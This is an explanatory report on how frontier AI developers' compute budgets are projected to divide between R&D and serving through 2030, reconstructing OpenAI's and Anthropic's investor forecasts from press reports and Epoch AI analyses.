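# How frontier AI developers' compute budgets are projected to divide between training, research and serving through 2030

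## What a compute budget contains and how it was divided at the start

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Their largest expense is computing power, or "compute", which means time on specialised chips in data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta mostly own their chips. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press reports used in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the 2026 figure at $50 billion in testimony cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

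A developer needs computing power both to build new models and to run existing ones for its customers. The same chips can do either job to some extent, so serving customers takes chip time away from research. Forecasts of how spending will divide between these uses reach as far as 2030, and forecasters revise them every few months. Comparing the forecasts requires checking their definitions, because two forecasters can use "training" or "inference" to mean quite different things.

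### The parts of the budget

A developer's compute budget is the amount in dollars that it spends on computing power in a year, whether it rents or owns the chips. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, for any purpose. Serving is the inference a developer does for customers, whether or not they pay, and the serving share is the percentage of the compute budget spent on serving.

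Everything else is R&D compute. Investor documents often label it "training" or "research compute", but "training" is misleading because the final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) lists the other parts: experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (training material that models write), tests of ideas that may not work, and whole models that the company never releases. Published costs of "training a model" usually cover only the final run, so they leave out most of what the model cost to develop.

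### Activities that are hard to place

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. The model attempts many tasks, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Generating those attempts is inference, and it makes up much of the work, though customers never see the output. The purpose is R&D, but what the chips do is similar to serving, and it uses them inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix, which suggests how rough these numbers are.

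Generating synthetic data raises the same problem, as does other internal inference, which a developer runs for itself, for example when its AI agents write code or carry out experiments. All of this is R&D compute, even when it uses the same model and chips that customers use. A forecast that "inference" will take most of the world's AI chips may therefore include a large amount of research.

Answering free users' queries is serving, but a company may book the cost as marketing. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) draws on reports in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion on paying users. The remaining 40 to 50% went on free users. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI put this cost under sales and marketing in 2025 but not in 2024, because its reported sales and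 marketing spending rose from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025.

OpenAI's audited accounts weaken the guess that it books the cost of computing for free users under sales and marketing. The journalist Ed Zitron published the accounts in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Sales and marketing expenses jumped from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025, and people familiar with the matter confirmed the second figure to the Financial Times for *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*. But only $527 million of the $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier, fell under sales and marketing. Either other suppliers did most of the computing for free users or OpenAI booked much of the cost somewhere else.

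An AI developer's gross margin depends heavily on whether free users' computing is counted. Gross margin is the part of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, which for an AI developer is mostly serving. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13.1 billion, it is roughly 66% if only paying users' computing counts and roughly 33% if everyone's does. Fortune (2025) reported a finding by The Information that OpenAI had better compute margins than Anthropic, but the comparison covered only paid accounts, and most people use the free version of ChatGPT. If serving was about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute budget, leaving free users out of the count altogether would also reduce serving's share to little more than a third.

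Cloud companies also sell access to the developers' models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its Claude models there and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from the products that Microsoft built on its models, and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's own practice in deciding whether to count this compute, all of which is used for serving, and estimates that the decision changes its totals for the two companies by 10 to 25%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Adding 25% to the total for Microsoft's platforms would raise the serving share from about 50% to about 60%.

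### Dollars, FLOP and gigawatts

Forecasters state the split in three units, and a share in one unit is not equivalent to a share in another. Dollars measure spending over a year. FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer, measure the size of a training run. Gigawatts measure capacity, as the electrical power that a developer's data centres can draw at a given moment.

A compute budget can divide differently when measured in power than in computing, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI counts chips in "H100 equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that the industry relied on in 2023 and 2024. Inside a data centre, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. Its successor, the GB200, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, which makes it roughly 1.75 times as efficient. If a developer gives half its power to training on GB200s and half to serving on H100s,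 training has 50% of the gigawatts but about 64% of the potential FLOP. Efficiency gains also explain why OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power capacity. The capacity tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9, while Epoch AI estimates that computing power roughly quadrupled each year.

Comparisons in dollars and gigawatts can differ even more. In 2025 Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, about 42% of OpenAI's total. But at the end of that year it had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's, if an OpenAI memo to investors is right about its rival. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including that Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, and so added little to annual spending, and that Anthropic relies heavily on cheaper chips made by Amazon and Google. A difference in accounting is also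 possible.

A final training run takes a larger share of R&D FLOP than of R&D spending because it keeps its chips busier. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste a lot of chip time on waiting, failed jobs and debugging, whereas engineers work hard to keep a final run going without interruption. If a final run got twice as many operations out of each chip-hour as the rest of R&D did, and took a tenth of R&D spending, it would account for about 18% of R&D FLOP.

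FLOP are a poor measure of serving capacity because the speed at which a model produces text also depends on how fast the chips move data. In a November 2026 *Data Insights* item, Epoch AI estimated that "agentic inference capacity", the capacity to run AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in operations grew 2.6-fold.

### The split in 2024

The best starting point is Epoch AI's 2025 breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending. Its figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was amortizing the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, and so estimated actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. Because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes "training" from "research",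 Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute. That is about 74% of the total, or 69% without the two-year assumption.

The documents predate the last quarter of 2024, so their figures for that quarter are projections. Epoch AI still considers the totals about right, because OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and was losing a lot of money, and because $1.8 billion of inference implies a believable margin of about 50%. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting together, which would raise the serving share from 26% to 32%. The audited 2024 accounts that Zitron published show $7.81 billion for research and development (R&D) and $2.65 billion for cost of revenue. Both lines can include costs other than computing, especially salaries in the case of R&D, so they are consistent with Epoch AI's figures but don't confirm them. A split of roughly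 70% R&D to 30% serving is a reasonable summary, excluding inference on Microsoft's own platforms.

The share of R&D compute that went into final training runs is a separate and less certain estimate. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of those ranges give about $130 million and the high ends nearly $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at an extreme together. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the training FLOP and converted them to dollars at standard prices. The total was around $500 million, or about 10% of R&D compute spending and 7% of the whole compute budget.

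Evidence from one company in one year is limited, but disclosures from two Chinese developers have since provided a check. MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu used $141 million for MiniMax, from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. They matched each period with the models released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development months before releasing it. To estimate the cost of each final training run, they divided its estimated FLOP by the speed the chips would have achieved in practice, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They used a simulation with 50,000 random draws to estimate the uncertainty in the result.

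| Developer | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute | Share in final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the R&D spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what the leaders learned from experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. The three cases still support the simpler finding that final runs are a minority of R&D compute, both at a company spending billions and at two spending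 a few hundred million.

The Chinese filings also show how small serving can be at a young developer. Epoch AI's tables of company spending have Z.ai paying $183 million for R&D compute and $9 million for inference in the first half of 2025, a serving share of 5%. For MiniMax they have $142 million and $38 million, or 21%, over the first three quarters of 2025. (That R&D figure is almost the same as Denain and Wu's for a period one quarter longer, so one of the two periods is probably wrong.)

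### From shares to amounts

A falling share for R&D is easily mistaken for a falling R&D budget. The two are linked by a simple identity:

R&D budget = total budget × (1 − serving share)

A developer that spends $10 billion on compute, 70% of it on R&D, has $7 billion for R&D and $3 billion for serving. If some years later it spends $50 billion and the R&D share has fallen to 50%, it would have $25 billion for each. Its R&D budget would still have grown about 3.6-fold, while its serving budget would have grown more than eightfold.

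In general, if the total grows by a factor *g* while the serving share rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁, R&D spending shrinks only when

*g* < (1 − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₁)

The right-hand side is the old R&D share divided by the new one. For a developer that starts with 30% of its compute budget in serving, it works out as follows.

| New serving share | New R&D share | Growth in total budget that keeps R&D spending level |
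|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.4 times |
| 70% | 30% | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 20% | 3.5 times |
| 90% | 10% | 7 times |

OpenAI's recent growth exceeds even what the last row requires. The $50 billion that Brockman gave for 2026 is more than seven times the company's spending in 2024, so if serving took 90% of it, the remaining 10% would still match the $5 billion spent on R&D compute in 2024. Growth at that pace cannot last indefinitely. The more it slows, the smaller the shift towards serving needed to reduce R&D spending, and if the total stays flat, any rise in the serving share reduces it.

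The condition applies to spending in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the computing AI chips deliver per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, an R&D budget could fall by more than a fifth in a year and still buy as much computing as before. For final training runs, the identity must also include their share of R&D compute, which was about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024. A developer can raise that share by cutting back on experiments, so the largest training runs could keep growing for a while on a flat R&D budget.

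## What OpenAI has told investors

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish its forecasts. Journalists, mostly at The Information, the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and CNBC, have reported them from documents that OpenAI prepared for investors and business partners. Their articles rarely reproduce the documents, and they use the terms "inference", "computing costs", "compute" and "infrastructure", sometimes for what may be the same figure.

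The table lists the main totals in the order OpenAI forecast them. The first three cash-flow figures are sums of rounded yearly amounts and measure "cash burn". The later two measure "free cash flow", which may be defined slightly differently.

| Forecast | Computing total through 2030 | What it covers | Revenue in 2030 | Net cash flow, 2026–2030 | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | not reported | – | about $174 billion | +$14 billion | The Information |
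| Third quarter of 2025 | over $150 billion | inference, or all "computing costs" | about $200 billion | −$69 billion | The Information |
| February 2026 | $665 billion | training and running models | about $280 billion | −$179 billion | The Information |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | "compute" | over $280 billion | not reported | CNBC |
| May 2026 | not reported | – | not reported | −$305 billion | Financial Times |
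| July 2026 | about $750 billion | computing infrastructure | not reported | not reported | Wall Street Journal |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | computing power and infrastructure | $350 billion | −$278 billion | Financial Times |

### Two forecasts in 2025

In early 2025 OpenAI expected its cash burn (cash spent minus cash received) to peak at about $20 billion in 2027 and give way to a surplus in 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, which relays figures from The Information. The training budget for 2025 was about $7 billion.

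By the third quarter OpenAI had raised that budget to over $9 billion and expected to spend $19 billion on training in 2026. It now expected to burn $115 billion in cash from 2025 through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. The Information attributed the increase to data-centre expenses and the computing costs of developing AI, which OpenAI expected to grow faster than its revenue.

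Accounts of this forecast differ on what a figure of $150 billion covers. The Decoder describes it as the cost of inference through 2030, while Fortune (2025) describes it as computing costs from 2025 through 2030, which would include training. The Decoder's version is more plausible. OpenAI expected about $550 billion of revenue over those six years, so spending $150 billion on inference would mean an average gross margin of about 73%, close to the company's goal at the time of 70% by 2029. The title of a column in The Information, Efrati and Muppidi's *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*, also gives a much larger figure for computing as a whole.

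Part of the 2025 plan does not clearly belong to either R&D or serving. The Decoder reports nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres and custom chips by 2030. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, reports almost $100 billion for backup data-centre capacity to meet unforeseen demand from future products and research. If both figures describe the same spending, OpenAI was planning a large reserve of capacity that it could later use for either R&D or serving.

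Smith also mentions computing deals worth up to $1.4 trillion over eight years. That total cannot be compared with those in the table, because the deals run past 2030 and OpenAI signed the latest of them after making the forecast.

### February 2026

The next revision was much larger. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion through 2030 on training and running its AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which draws on the same report, training would take nearly $440 billion, including $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure was two-thirds higher than the $19 billion OpenAI had forecast about half a year earlier.

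The $665 billion is spending before revenue is subtracted, and OpenAI expected its customers to pay for most of it. The Decoder's opening summary mistakenly calls it "cash burn", but the yearly cash figures in the same article add up to a net burn of about $179 billion for 2026 through 2030.

Two reports in The Information suggest that OpenAI expects revenue of roughly $680 billion from 2026 through 2030. OpenAI's forecast from the third quarter of 2025 projected about $535 billion for those years, and The Information wrote that the new forecast was about 27% higher. In May 2026 it reported that OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, which entitled Microsoft to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, could have cost OpenAI as much as $135 billion through 2030, which is 20% of $675 billion.

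CNBC reported a lower compute total in the same month, about $600 billion through 2030, and a source gave Reuters the same figure in a story CGTN carried. The higher and lower totals probably come from the same forecast, since CNBC reported projected 2030 revenue of more than $280 billion and The Decoder's figures for OpenAI's lines of business that year add up to $282.5 billion.

But a total of $600 billion seems too low if training takes $440 billion. That would leave $160 billion for serving, or 24% of revenue, while OpenAI's forecast gross margins of 52 to 67% imply that serving costs at least 33% of revenue. The $600 billion figure therefore probably omits something that the $665 billion includes, though it could also be a cautious round number for public use.

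### May and July 2026

The Information reported in May 2026 that a new agreement with Microsoft was expected to save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. OpenAI's forecast cash burn still grew. The Financial Times later put the company's May projection at about $305 billion for 2026 through 2030, up from the $179 billion implied by the February figures. A July projection lowered it to $278 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, explains that burn could fall while planned computing grew because partners are financing much of the construction, so part of the cost does not appear in OpenAI's own cash flow.

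Two different compute totals date from July. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal reported about $750 billion through 2030, 25% above February's $600 billion. Quartz (2026) attributes the increase to new deals with cloud companies. The other total, $856 billion, comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal and that the Financial Times reported in September. It covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power, so it may include buildings or equipment that the $750 billion leaves out. Stan warns that, for the same reason, part of the 43% increase from February's $600 billion could reflect a change in what is counted.

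Neither Stan nor 鲍, in the fuller Chinese account *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, divides the $856 billion between training and serving, but the revenue forecast allows a rough guess. 鲍 puts OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 through 2030 at about $840 billion. If gross margins stayed between 52% and 67%, serving would cost $277 billion to $403 billion, or 32% to 47% of the total. The remaining $453 billion to $579 billion would go to R&D compute and any other infrastructure. 鲍 also reports that OpenAI has cut prices sharply to win business customers. Lower prices mean more computing per dollar of revenue, which makes the upper end of the serving range more likely.

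### R&D compute year by year

The February forecast is detailed enough to reconstruct R&D compute for each year. The category that reporters call "training" almost certainly covers all R&D compute, because its budget for one year is $32 billion.

The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from The Information, and those for later years come from charts of investor documents that the Wall Street Journal published in April 2026. A newsletter essay, *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, reports that the charts show $121 billion in 2028 and a higher amount in 2029. Not all of the essay's numbers are sound, since it puts OpenAI's 2025 training spending at $25 billion, while TechSpot gives $19.18 billion for all R&D expenses in that year's accounts. Still, the Journal's documents seem to contain the same forecast that The Information saw, because both show OpenAI losing $85 billion in 2028.

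Subtracting $32 billion, $65 billion and $121 billion from $440 billion leaves $222 billion for R&D compute in 2029 and 2030 together, an average of $111 billion a year. Spending on R&D compute must therefore drop below its 2028 level of $121 billion in at least one of those years. If it is above $121 billion in 2029, it must be below $101 billion in 2030. Spending of $125 billion in 2029, for example, would be followed by a 22% fall to $97 billion in 2030.

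Small errors in the inputs would not change the conclusion that R&D compute spending falls. Keeping it at $121 billion through 2030 would take a five-year total of about $460 billion, but The Information reported "nearly" $440 billion. If that figure also covers 2025, even less remains for 2030.

### Two estimates of serving

The simplest way to estimate spending on serving is to subtract training from the February total. This gives $225 billion through 2030, or 34% of the compute budget, but no yearly figures.

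Gross margins offer another route. If serving is the only direct cost of OpenAI's products, then

serving = revenue × (1 − gross margin)

The reported margins of 52 to 67% have no years attached, so the natural assumption is that they rise evenly from 52% in 2026 to 67% in 2030. At a 52% margin, revenue of $30 billion in 2026 implies serving costs of $14.4 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, forecasts $14.1 billion for OpenAI's inference costs that year, so the method works well at least for 2026. Adding $32 billion of R&D compute brings the total to about $46 billion, a little below the $50 billion in Brockman's testimony, which Quartz reported in May.

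The reports also omit revenue for 2028 and 2029. About $307 billion of the estimated $680 billion for the period remains for these two years, and the table divides it in the same proportion as the forecast from the third quarter of 2025. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and a tilde marks estimates.

| Year | Revenue | R&D compute | Serving | Serving share | R&D compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
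| 2026 | 30 | 32 | ~14 | 31% | 107% |
| 2027 | 62 | 65 | ~27 | 30% | 105% |
| 2028 | ~125 | 121 | ~51 | 29% | 97% |
| 2029 | ~182 | ~125 | ~67 | 35% | 69% |
| 2030 | 280 | ~97 | ~92 | 49% | 35% |
| 2026–2030 | ~680 | 440 | ~252 | 36% | 65% |

The two estimates of serving, $225 billion and $252 billion, differ by 12%, which is close for numbers assembled from several news reports. The gap may still be meaningful, because serving would cost only $225 billion if OpenAI reached its best forecast margin, 67%, from the start. Either the $665 billion omits some serving costs or the gross margin reflects some costs other than computing.

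On these figures, the serving share hardly changes before 2029, because R&D compute roughly doubles each year along with revenue. Most of the rise comes in 2030, when the total compute budget stops growing, at about $190 billion, and any added spending on serving comes out of R&D. The fall in R&D compute accounts for about half of that year's increase in the serving share. If R&D compute stayed at $125 billion, the share would reach a little over 42% instead of 49%.

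Serving's share of the 2030 compute budget also depends on OpenAI's gross margin, and a lower margin would raise it. If the margin were still 52% that year, serving would cost $134 billion and take 58% of the budget.

### Free users, Microsoft and other costs

The margin method counts all serving only if OpenAI's gross margin includes the cost of computing for free users. The "compute margin" that Fortune reported excludes that cost, but the forecasts use an "adjusted gross margin". This measure appears to include it, because its 2025 value of 33% matches the margin calculated with free users' computing included.

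OpenAI could have changed the definition for later years, but then the two estimates of serving would no longer agree. If the forecast margins leave out free users, and free users take 40% of inference, serving would cost about $420 billion over the five years, nearly twice what remains of the $665 billion after training. The 40% is the low end of the range that Sevilla and colleagues drew from press reports for 2025. With the changed definition, the estimates could agree only if the $665 billion also left out free users, which would be odd for a total described as the cost of running and training OpenAI's AI.

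OpenAI also forecast in the third quarter of 2025 that free users would generate about $110 billion from 2026 through 2030, from shopping commissions and possibly advertising, with gross margins reaching 80 to 85%. Once free users' queries earn advertising revenue, the computing behind them is a direct cost of that revenue, so OpenAI has less reason to book it as marketing.

Payments to Microsoft could also distort the method. If the adjusted gross margin counted the 20% revenue share as a cost, OpenAI's 2025 margin would have been about 16%, not 33%. The forecast margins therefore probably exclude it, so the May agreement should have changed OpenAI's cash flow but not the estimates of serving.

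The cash-flow forecast provides a separate check on the whole reconstruction. Subtracting R&D compute, serving and the forecast cash flow from each year's revenue leaves the amount OpenAI must have allowed for everything else, such as salaries, sales and payments to Microsoft. That amount is about $9 billion in 2026, $27 billion in 2027, $38 billion in 2028, $41 billion in 2029 and $52 billion in 2030, a steady rise that one would expect of a growing company. If R&D compute had instead stayed at $125 billion in 2030, everything else would have had to fall from $41 billion in 2029 to $24 billion. This supports the fall in R&D compute without using the $440 billion total to derive the 2030 figure.

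Paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue would have cost OpenAI $56 billion in 2030, more than the $52 billion that the reconstruction leaves for all costs other than compute. OpenAI may already have expected to pay Microsoft a smaller share by then. If not, either its compute spending that year would have to be lower than the table shows, or some of the bills would have to fall due later.

### Why forecast a fall in R&D compute?

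A comparison of OpenAI's successive cash-flow forecasts, in billions of dollars, gives some reason to doubt the last year.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −8 | −20 | −11 | +12 | +41 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −17 | −35 | −47 | −8 | +38 |
| February 2026 | −25 | −57 | −85 | −51 | +39 |

Within about a year, OpenAI raised its forecast deficit for 2028 from $11 billion to $85 billion and changed its forecast for 2029 from a surplus to a deficit of $51 billion. The forecast surplus for 2030 stayed at about $40 billion. That figure looks more like a target that OpenAI adjusted other numbers to meet than an output of the forecast.

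The projected 2030 surplus depends largely on R&D compute spending falling from $125 billion to $97 billion. If that spending stayed at $125 billion, the surplus would be about $11 billion. If it grew by a tenth in 2030, there would be no surplus.

A company that needs to raise tens of billions of dollars has an obvious motive to plan this way. Investors who accept years of losses want to see when the losses will end, and much of the company's value to them lies in its later profits. R&D compute is the easiest large cost to cut in a forecast because cutting it doesn't immediately reduce revenue, whereas a forecast of lower serving costs must also assume lower revenue or better margins. OpenAI will also have to operate within its near-term budgets soon, but it can revise its 2030 budget several times before then.

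OpenAI's investor documents also include a version of profit that leaves out "compute for research", according to *OpenAI vs Anthropic*. On that measure, OpenAI expected a small pretax operating profit in 2026. In a forecast where R&D compute eventually shrinks relative to revenue, the company's actual profit moves closer to this more flattering figure.

Between the third quarter of 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for 2030 by $80 billion but barely changed its forecast surplus, so its forecast spending for that year rose by nearly $80 billion. An earlier set of projections for 2025 to 2030, which The Information charted, already showed R&D compute levelling off, with less-than-linear growth.

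Several developments could justify lower spending on R&D compute, of which cheaper chips are the least speculative. At the historical rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimates, $97 billion in 2030 would buy about as much computing as $125 billion in 2029. The supply of computing for OpenAI's researchers would then be flat, which would still be an abrupt change after several years of doubling budgets.

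A shortage of capacity could also make serving the better use of chips. At a gross margin of 67%, each dollar spent on serving brings in about three dollars of revenue in the same year, provided that customers are waiting for capacity. A dollar spent on R&D compute brings in revenue later, and only if it leads to a model that attracts more business. If larger research budgets stopped producing noticeably better models, it would make sense to move chips to serving.

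Competition is the main argument against expecting such a shift. OpenAI can cut back safely only if its rivals do too, or if customers stop caring which model is best. 鲍's account of price cuts forced by Anthropic and by cheap open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) does not suggest that a market leader can cut back safely. OpenAI also raised its training figure for the year in progress or the year ahead in both revisions where reporters gave one.

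OpenAI's capacity plans are also hard to reconcile with a compute budget that stops growing in 2030. *OpenAI vs Anthropic* cites an April 2026 investor memo in which OpenAI aimed for 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged perhaps 1.25 gigawatts, so each gigawatt cost roughly $13 billion a year. At that price, the $190 billion in the reconstruction would pay for fewer than 15 gigawatts. Unless capacity becomes much cheaper or much of it arrives at the very end of 2030, OpenAI will need a larger budget than it forecast in February, as its July totals also suggest. With a larger budget, R&D compute might not have to fall to make room for serving.

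Much of this capacity is already under contract. 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”* lists commitments of $138 billion to Amazon over eight years and $250 billion to Microsoft on an undisclosed schedule, as well as contracts with Oracle for 6 gigawatts. These contracts make it harder for OpenAI to reduce its total computing than to change how it divides that computing between training, research and serving. If customers buy less than OpenAI expects, it will still have to pay for much of the computing, and its researchers may get more of it than forecast.

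## What Anthropic has told investors, and what Google, Meta and xAI disclose

Anthropic's forecasts, like OpenAI's, became public mainly through journalists who saw investor documents. Anthropic forecasts a much smaller compute budget than OpenAI does, with a larger share for serving. Its forecasts include a base case and an optimistic case, and journalists often quote a figure without saying which case it comes from.

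### The base case and the optimistic case

In early 2025 Anthropic projected 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its base case and $34.5 billion in its optimistic case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*.

They also differ on when the company stops burning cash. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Is on Track to Turn a Profit Much Faster Than OpenAI*, from November 2025, gives the base case from summer 2025, in which cash burn falls from about 70% of revenue in 2025 to a third in 2026 and 9% in 2027, and Anthropic breaks even in 2028. Muppidi's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow* reports the optimistic case from the same summer, in which cash flow turns positive in 2027 and reaches $17 billion in 2028 on revenue of $70 billion. The newsletter essay *OpenAI vs Anthropic* seems to mix the two cases, since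 it gives Anthropic both a positive cash flow and a 9% burn rate for 2027.

In December 2025, Anthropic raised the revenue forecast in its optimistic case to as much as $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027. The Information reported that costs were growing even faster and had delayed positive cash flow to 2028. Stock News' *Claude and ClawdBot Ignite AI Agent Frenzy!* (2026) gives projected revenue of $148 billion for 2029 and cash flow of $2.2 billion for 2028. That cash flow is nearly $15 billion lower than in the optimistic case from about half a year earlier.

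### $80 billion to serve and $100 billion to train

The Information reported on 18 February 2026 that Anthropic expected to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $80 billion to run its models through 2029, plus $100 billion for training, according to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites. That makes serving about 44% of a $180 billion compute budget.

The totals fit the optimistic case, though the summary does not specify which case they belong to. If revenue grows at a constant rate between 2027 and 2029, it would be about $90 billion in 2028 and $311 billion for 2026 through 2029 combined. Serving costs of $80 billion would then mean an average gross margin of 74%, and Anthropic had previously forecast a margin above 70% by 2027. With much lower revenue, the same costs would mean a much lower margin.

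PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) reports that the cloud companies also take a cut when their customers buy Anthropic's models. Anthropic expected to pay them $1.9 billion in 2026 and $6.4 billion in 2027. Those amounts are 11% and 12% of its optimistic revenue forecasts. The payments are a cost of sales and buy no computing, so they do not belong in the compute budget. They may partly explain why The Decoder gives a larger total, roughly $200 billion, for Anthropic's budget for the three clouds by 2029.

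Single-year figures are available only for the start of the period. For 2025, Deep News' *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast* (2026) reports $4.1 billion for training and an expected gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies about $2.7 billion for serving. For 2026, Stock News reports $12 billion for training and about $7 billion for serving paying users. The last two rows of the table assume that the February totals start in 2026, but starting them in 2025 would barely change the shares. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

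| Period | Training | Serving | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.1 | ~2.7 | 40% |
| 2026 | 12 | ~7 | 37% |
| 2027–2029 | ~88 | ~73 | 45% |
| 2026–2029 | 100 | 80 | 44% |

The two amounts for 2025 add up to $6.8 billion, which is Anthropic's whole cloud bill for that year, so "training" must mean all R&D compute here, as it does in OpenAI's documents.

The Wall Street Journal's charts of April 2026 provide another data point. *OpenAI vs Anthropic* puts Anthropic's training costs at roughly $30 billion, apparently for 2028. If spending grows at an even rate from $12 billion in 2026 to $30 billion in 2028, it reaches about $19 billion in 2027 and leaves $39 billion for 2029. R&D compute would then grow by a little under 60% a year through 2028 and by 30% in 2029. Under Anthropic's plan, R&D compute keeps growing, though more slowly, at least through 2029, while OpenAI's forecast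 requires it to fall by 2030.

The same essay reports that, excluding training, Anthropic expects $2.10 of revenue per dollar of compute by 2028 and OpenAI expects $1.60. If that were right, their gross margins would be 52% and about 38%. Both had forecast higher margins, so the ratio probably measures something else and doesn't help in working out the compute split.

### The same years at OpenAI

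The Information compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans in late 2025. OpenAI projected spending about $235 billion on training and running its models from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic's optimistic forecast was under $78 billion, less than a third as much, although the two companies expected similar revenue growth. Both plans then grew, but the ratio between them hardly changed. The table compares Anthropic's February totals with the year-by-year reconstruction of OpenAI's February forecast, in billions of dollars.

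| 2026–2029 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | ~311 | ~399 | 78% |
| R&D compute | 100 | ~343 | 29% |
| Serving | 80 | ~159 | 50% |
| Compute budget | 180 | ~502 | 36% |
| Serving share | 44% | 32% | – |

R&D compute accounts for three-quarters of the $322 billion gap. OpenAI planned to spend 86 cents on R&D compute for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic 32 cents. Their serving shares differ partly because Anthropic's figures include serving on the cloud companies' own platforms, while OpenAI's have not included serving on Microsoft's.

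Anthropic's February figures were soon out of date. Anthropic then agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years, which Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) called a change in strategy for a relatively frugal company. It also announced a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year*, a filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, shows that Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for computing through 2029. Spread evenly, the three contracts cost about $65 billion a year, compared with an average of $45 billion in the February forecast.

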